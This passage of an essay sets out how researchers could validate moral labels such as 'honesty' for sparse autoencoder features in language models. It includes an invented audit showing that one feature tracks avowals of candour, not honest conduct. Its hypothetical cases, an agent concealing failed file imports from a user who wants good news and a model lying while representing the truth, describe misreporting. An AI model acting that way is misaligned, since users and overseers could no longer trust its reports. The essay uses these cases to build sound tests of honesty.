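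Campbell and Fiske also warned that two measures may agree only because they share a method, so they recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. Suppose researchers write 100 situations twice, once as a story and once as a chat. Suppose also that the honesty feature's activations on the stories correlate at 0.62 with a politeness feature's activations on the same stories, but at only 0.28 with its own activations on the matching chats. These results would count against the name "honesty", because the feature correlates more strongly with a feature for a different trait in the same format than with itself in another format.

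When two measures of a trait correlate less than expected, Cronbach and Meehl point out, the fault could be in either measure or in the idea of the trait. They describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A test that contradicted his rating might be no worse a measure than the rating itself. Likewise, when a feature's activation doesn't match a judge model's rating of whether a passage shows honesty, the rating may be wrong.

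A psychological test for anxiety compares people, whereas most tests of features compare passages of text. Even perfect correlations across passages would therefore validate an honesty feature only as a measure of honesty in text. To validate it as a measure of the model's honesty, researchers would have to compare the model's own answers, or several versions of the model that differ in truthfulness.

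Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations for validating measures, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A label's long and frequent use is therefore poor evidence that it is right.

### Evidence for each of the four claims

| Claim | Additional evidence it needs | A name it permits |
|---|---|---|
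| Wording | The label predicts activations on new passages, including weak ones, better than a random baseline and better than rival labels | "Fires on 'to be honest' and similar phrases" |
| Concept | The feature fires on honest conduct in unfamiliar wording, ignores honest words without the conduct, and passes the tests against politeness, confession and accuracy | "Represents honest conduct in text" |
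| Behaviour | The feature is active when the model itself answers honestly, and steering it changes how often the answers are true, by more than random directions do | "Raises the share of true reports" |
| Motive | Honesty explains the answers better than approval, habit or fear of discovery does, across different situations and costs | "Reports faults so that the user is not misled" |

The behaviour claim can be true even if the concept claim is false. But anyone who explains the model's conduct as "honesty" needs both to be true, because that name describes what the feature represents as well as what it does.

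### When a feature represents honesty

The concept claim depends on the word "represents", and philosophers usually require more than a correlation before they use that word. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes, but this requires no mind or purpose. An activation could likewise carry a great deal of information about honesty without affecting anything the model does later.

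Information alone also can't distinguish a correct representation from a mistaken one. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone who wears prisms that shift the view and reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual signals still carry as much information about the object as anyone else's. Similarly, a feature that fired on every lie and on no truthful statement would be as informative about honesty as one that did the reverse, but "honesty" would be the wrong name for it.

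Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can get the property wrong.

Misrepresentation helps explain a model's mistakes. In Harding's example, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. In a moral version of the example, a model trusts a con artist. If its honesty feature fires on the con artist, the feature probably represents what the model takes to be honest. That would justify the name better than if the feature fired only on cases that people had labeled honest.

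To test use, Harding describes an intervention that reduces the information about the property and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. If the output gets worse, the model was using that information. Let h be the activation, a(h) the activation after the intervention, and g a probe that reads the property from it. The intervention reduces the information if

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the way the model's later layers read h. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the probe's prediction. A probe that is 95 percent sure a passage shows honesty has an entropy of 0.29 bits. If the intervention leaves it only 50 percent sure, the entropy rises to 1 bit.

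Strong negative steering can fail this test. Suppose it makes the probe 95 percent sure that the passage shows dishonesty. The probe's entropy is still 0.29 bits, so the intervention has replaced the information with its opposite instead of removing it. If the model then lies, this shows that the direction can push it towards lying, but not whether the model relied on the feature when it answered honestly.

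Philosophers disagree about parts of this list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical condition on information and a related one on use, but drops the one on misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim they are necessary and sufficient.

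Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the two conditions that Ronge and colleagues adopted. One concerns when a part of the model is active, and the other concerns what changes when researchers alter it. An honesty feature could satisfy both when the model processes a novel, even if the feature has nothing to do with the model's own truthfulness. It might fire when a seller admits a fault, and suppressing it might stop the model from predicting that the buyer will trust the seller. Freiesleben also says that he means representation in the scientific sense, as the letter m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, so satisfying his conditions doesn't make a feature a mental state.

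Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a higher standard, because they want to know when an internal representation of truth resembles a belief. They give four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results when someone negates, rephrases or combines sentences.
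- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: it helps to determine the model's output.

None of these is enough alone. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested probes that were more than 80 percent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. A probe can also look accurate because it detects something that usually goes with truth, such as what most Westerners believe. An honesty feature should meet the same standard of coherence and treat "Ada did not hide the crack from the buyer" and "Ada let the buyer see the crack" alike.

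### What a motive adds

Having a belief is still different from having a motive. A model could correctly represent that its report will mislead the user, and use this to make the report more convincing. It would then meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for belief while lying. Honesty is the motive only if the model treats the fact that a report would mislead someone as a reason not to give it, and gives a true report for that reason.

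A general motive of honesty should guide a model's conduct in many situations, including ones unlike anything in its training. If a model admits that a file import failed but invents references for an essay, it may have learned a habit specific to files.

A motive should also compete with other considerations. People with an ordinary concern for honesty sometimes lie when the truth would have very bad consequences, and are less likely to lie when the lie would do more harm. A model that reports faults at the same rate whatever the consequences might have an extremely strong motive, or it might be following a fixed routine. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give the model stronger reasons not to report faults, or look inside it for signs of a conflict.

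Finally, the motive should still explain the act when the wording and the incentives change. The shopkeeper who gives correct change to keep customers will cheat a tourist who is never coming back. For a model, the equivalent is to separate honesty from approval. Suppose an agent has failed to import two of ten files, and researchers vary what the user wants to hear, with and without removing a candidate feature's information. The results here are invented:

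| User's message | Reports the failure, feature intact | Reports the failure, information removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about any problems." | 96% | 95% |
| "I just want to hear that it worked." | 78% | 31% |

The feature makes a difference only where honesty and approval conflict. If it represented what pleases the user, removing the information should have reduced reporting in the top row. Fear of discovery could still explain the result, so the researchers would also need a task in which the user could never find out about the missing files.

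A person can act honestly without thinking about honesty. Someone who tells a buyer about a crack may be thinking only about the crack and the buyer. Similarly, if some consideration moves a model to report a fault, that consideration might be "the user doesn't know this", and the relevant feature might have a non-moral label about missing information. The "missing attachment" feature that Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.8 is closer to this kind of fact than any feature named after a virtue is. Searching feature labels for moral words could therefore miss the features most relevant to a motive.

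In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought that language models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, partly because the models didn't plan over the long term. This is less of an obstacle now that agents carry out long programming tasks, where researchers can vary the drawbacks of an action and check the agents' reports against records of what they did. Their other concern was whether models have anything like preferences, which is still unclear.

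### Can a single feature carry a motive?

One answer is that this question sets too high a standard for labels, which are working names that users should judge by how well they work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this pragmatic position on explanations in general, treating them as useful models for prediction, manipulation and control. Ronge and colleagues similarly want researchers to focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on predicting and controlling output.

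The history of measurement supports the pragmatists. People first judged temperature by touch, then found that thermometers gave more regular results, and scientists later explained heat by the motion of particles. Cronbach and Meehl use this example to show that research can legitimately start from a vague idea and a poor criterion. Researchers could hardly have begun if they had refused to name anything before they understood it.

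A name can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. Anthropic's "guilt and shame" label drew attention to a faulty training environment, but nobody has shown that it predicts what the model will do next. A working name therefore needs a stated use, which is easy to forget when the name is a moral word that readers already know how to apply to people.

A second group of arguments supports naming moral concepts outright. Some features respond to an abstract pattern in forms that a word detector would miss. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained only on text, but Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for unsafe code also fired on images of people bypassing security measures. A feature for backdoors, hidden ways into a computer system, fired on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. If a model can represent hidden access this generally,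 it could plausibly represent betrayal or honesty too. Avoiding a moral word for such a feature would make its name less accurate.

This is a good argument for allowing the concept claim when the evidence supports it. It doesn't show that the claim is justified for any particular moral label, and it doesn't support inferring a motive, since recognising a concealed camera is different from wanting to conceal one.

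The opposing view is that a motive can belong only to a circuit or to the whole model, not to a single feature. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence on individual units in neural networks and concluded that the activity of units named after human concepts is often only weakly associated with those concepts, and that the units don't share the concepts' function. This conclusion doesn't directly apply to sparse autoencoder features, because researchers developed them partly to avoid the problems of single neurons. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, adds that a network may hold representations in several kinds of structure at once, and features could be only one of them.

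A stronger reason is that a motive connects a fact (the buyer doesn't know about the crack), an act (telling her) and the alternatives to that act (staying quiet and making the sale). A feature has one activation at each token, which can show how strongly something is present but not how these parts relate. Harding also restricts her account to "subpersonal" representations, which belong to components of a system, whereas people normally attribute motives to the whole person.

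A single feature could be decisive if every influence on a model's decision to report a fault passed through it, so that removing it stopped the reports. Defenders of feature-level motives could point to such a case, but it would show only that the feature is necessary. A radio also goes silent when its fuse blows, although the fuse doesn't produce the music. Finding such a feature would be important, and "needed for reporting faults against the user's wishes" would be an accurate name for it, but the motive, if there were one, would involve everything that the feature connects.

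### What a circuit-level test would measure

Templeton and colleagues expect that "a truly satisfactory analysis would likely involve understanding the circuits" that their safety-related features belong to. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together turn information into an output.

Their closest approach to a circuit was a factual question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer, Sacramento, requires intermediate steps. Features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California contributed to it, although they ranked only 70th and 97th by activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. When the group asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the Lakers feature still affected the answer, but the California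 feature had little effect. A circuit-level test can therefore distinguish a feature that is a step in the model's processing from one that is merely active, though the group describes the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

For honesty, researchers could start with two runs that differ only in the record of the agent's work. One record shows two failed imports, and the other shows none. Let Y be the lead, in logits, of "failed" over "succeeded" at the relevant point in the agent's report. The researchers then repeat the clean run but give the feature the activation it had in the failure run, and call the new lead Y′. The share of the effect that passes through the feature is

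(Y′ − Y on the clean record) / (Y on the failure record − Y on the clean record)

Suppose the lead is −2 on the clean record and 3 on the failure record. If copying the feature's activation raises the lead from −2 to −1.5, the share is 0.5 / 5, or 10 percent. Most of the information about the failure must then reach the report in other ways, so naming the feature after the honest report would exaggerate the feature's role.

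To look for a motive, the researchers would also trace what comes before and after the feature. They might find one path from the failed import, through "the user doesn't know this", to an admission, and another from the user's wishes to a reassuring answer. They would then change the wording, the task and the incentives to see whether the same two paths still competed. If they did, that would be much better evidence of a motive than any single activation.

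Circuits are also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that several pathways may each be enough to produce the same behaviour, so that removing one changes nothing. Researchers can also find several incompatible circuits for one behaviour, and small changes in method can change which circuit they find. A circuit labelled "honesty" would need tests against rival explanations and randomised networks, just as a feature does.

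### An audit of a feature labelled "honesty"

The numbers in this example are invented. An explainer model labelled feature 7713 "honesty" based on 20 top-activating examples, including "I'll be honest with you", "frankly" and "truth be told".

The researchers begin with a detection test, using the label to classify 50 active and 50 silent passages. They classify 46 of each correctly, for a score of 0.92. The best score from 20 randomised networks is 0.79, which gives a p-value of about 0.048. These results give some support to the wording claim, but a rival label, "avowals of candour" (a speaker's announcements that he or she is being frank), scores 0.95. The two labels are too close for this test to show which is better.

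They therefore write 40 passages of each of several kinds before looking at the feature's activations.

| Kind of passage | Example | Passages on which the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Avowal by a truthful speaker | "I'll be honest with you, the engine is cracked." | 37 |
| Avowal by a liar | "I'll be straight with you, it has never broken down," said Ada, who had just had it towed. | 36 |
| Honest conduct, no avowal | Ada showed the buyer the crack. | 5 |
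| Neither | Ada painted over the crack. | 1 |
| Avowal in unusual words | "You won't like this, but I'm not going to sugar-coat it." | 29 |
| Honesty as a topic | "Schools should teach honesty." | 6 |
| Confession, no avowal | "I broke the vase." | 4 |
| Polite remark | "Thank you, that was very kind." | 1 |
| Accurate statement | "The Thames flows through London." | 1 |

The first four rows are a two-by-two test of honest conduct and avowal. The effect of honest conduct is (37 + 5 − 36 − 1) / 80 = 0.06, and the effect of an avowal is (37 + 36 − 5 − 1) / 80 = 0.84. This rules out "honesty" as a name for what the feature represents. The feature fires on most of the avowals in unusual words and on few passages about honesty, so it isn't just a detector for honest words. The evidence supports the claim that the feature represents the concept of avowal.

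The researchers next check how the dictionary has divided this concept. Feature 7713 misses 11 unusual avowals, and a neighbouring feature fires on 8 of them. A dictionary trained with another seed has a feature with nearly the same pattern, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

To test the behaviour claim, they collect 100 true and 100 false reports the model wrote about its own work. The feature fires in 12 of the true reports and 19 of the false ones. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and either way it is no evidence that the feature accompanies honest answers.

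They then steer the feature upward while the model writes 200 reports, and compare these with 200 unsteered reports and 200 written while steering equally far in random directions.

| Condition | Contains an avowal | True | Intact text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4% | 71% | 97% |
| Feature 7713 raised | 61% | 69% | 95% |
| Random directions | 5% | 70% | 96% |

Steering has a large and specific effect on avowals. The share of true reports falls by 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 11 to a rise of 7. Steering could still have a modest effect on truthfulness, but the test provides no evidence of one. The steered model also opens 38 of 100 recipes with phrases such as "I'll be frank", although nobody asked it to be frank.

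Suppressing the feature doesn't noticeably change the share of true reports either. The researchers have found no effect on honest conduct for a motive to explain, so they don't test for one. Backup pathways could be hiding a small contribution, but an undetected effect can't justify a name.

The evidence justifies the name "fires on avowals of candour". "Candour" alone would be too strong, because the feature fires almost as often when the speaker is lying. Someone who saw only "honesty, 0.92" might have used the feature to certify reports as truthful, although it fired slightly more often on the false ones.

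### Writing the name down

A literal description is the safest kind of name. "Fires on avowals of candour" describes an event, so it is harder to read as a trait of the model than "honesty" is. Literal names can be long and difficult to search for, though a dictionary can solve the search problem by storing "honesty" as a separate search term. They can also be too narrow. If a feature responds to honest conduct in every wording and setting that researchers try, naming it "sellers mention faults in cars" would understate what they found.

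Several descriptions are better than one when a feature fires on different patterns or when the tests support two descriptions equally, as they did for "sycophancy" and "lavish compliments in dialogue". But a long list is hard to use, and readers may remember only the most striking description. The descriptions should therefore come with the passages that would distinguish them.

If researchers report their test results and explain what each test measured, readers can judge the name for themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state what task their explanation is for and report the remaining error and uncertainty. This is too much work for most of the millions of features in a dictionary, so researchers could reserve it for those they use in monitoring, steering or published claims.

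Separate names for what activates a feature and what it changes are the most useful for moral labels, because readers so often infer one from the other. For feature 7713 the two happen to match, but for many features they don't. An entry for feature 7713 could combine all four practices:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fires on | Avowals of candour, by truthful and lying speakers alike |
| Effect when raised | Adds avowals of candour, even to recipes |
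| Main tests | Fires on 73 of 80 avowals in common words and 29 of 40 in unusual words, and on 5 of 40 honest acts without an avowal |
| Names tested and not supported | Honesty as a concept; honesty as an effect on the model's reports |
| Not tested | Any motive |
| Search terms | Honesty, frankness, sincerity |
| Valid for | The model version, layer, dictionary and steering strength in the tests |

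The last field is needed because a feature's effects can change as training continues, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview. After updating the model, developers should treat the old name as a hypothesis again and repeat at least the two-by-two test and the steering comparison before relying on it.
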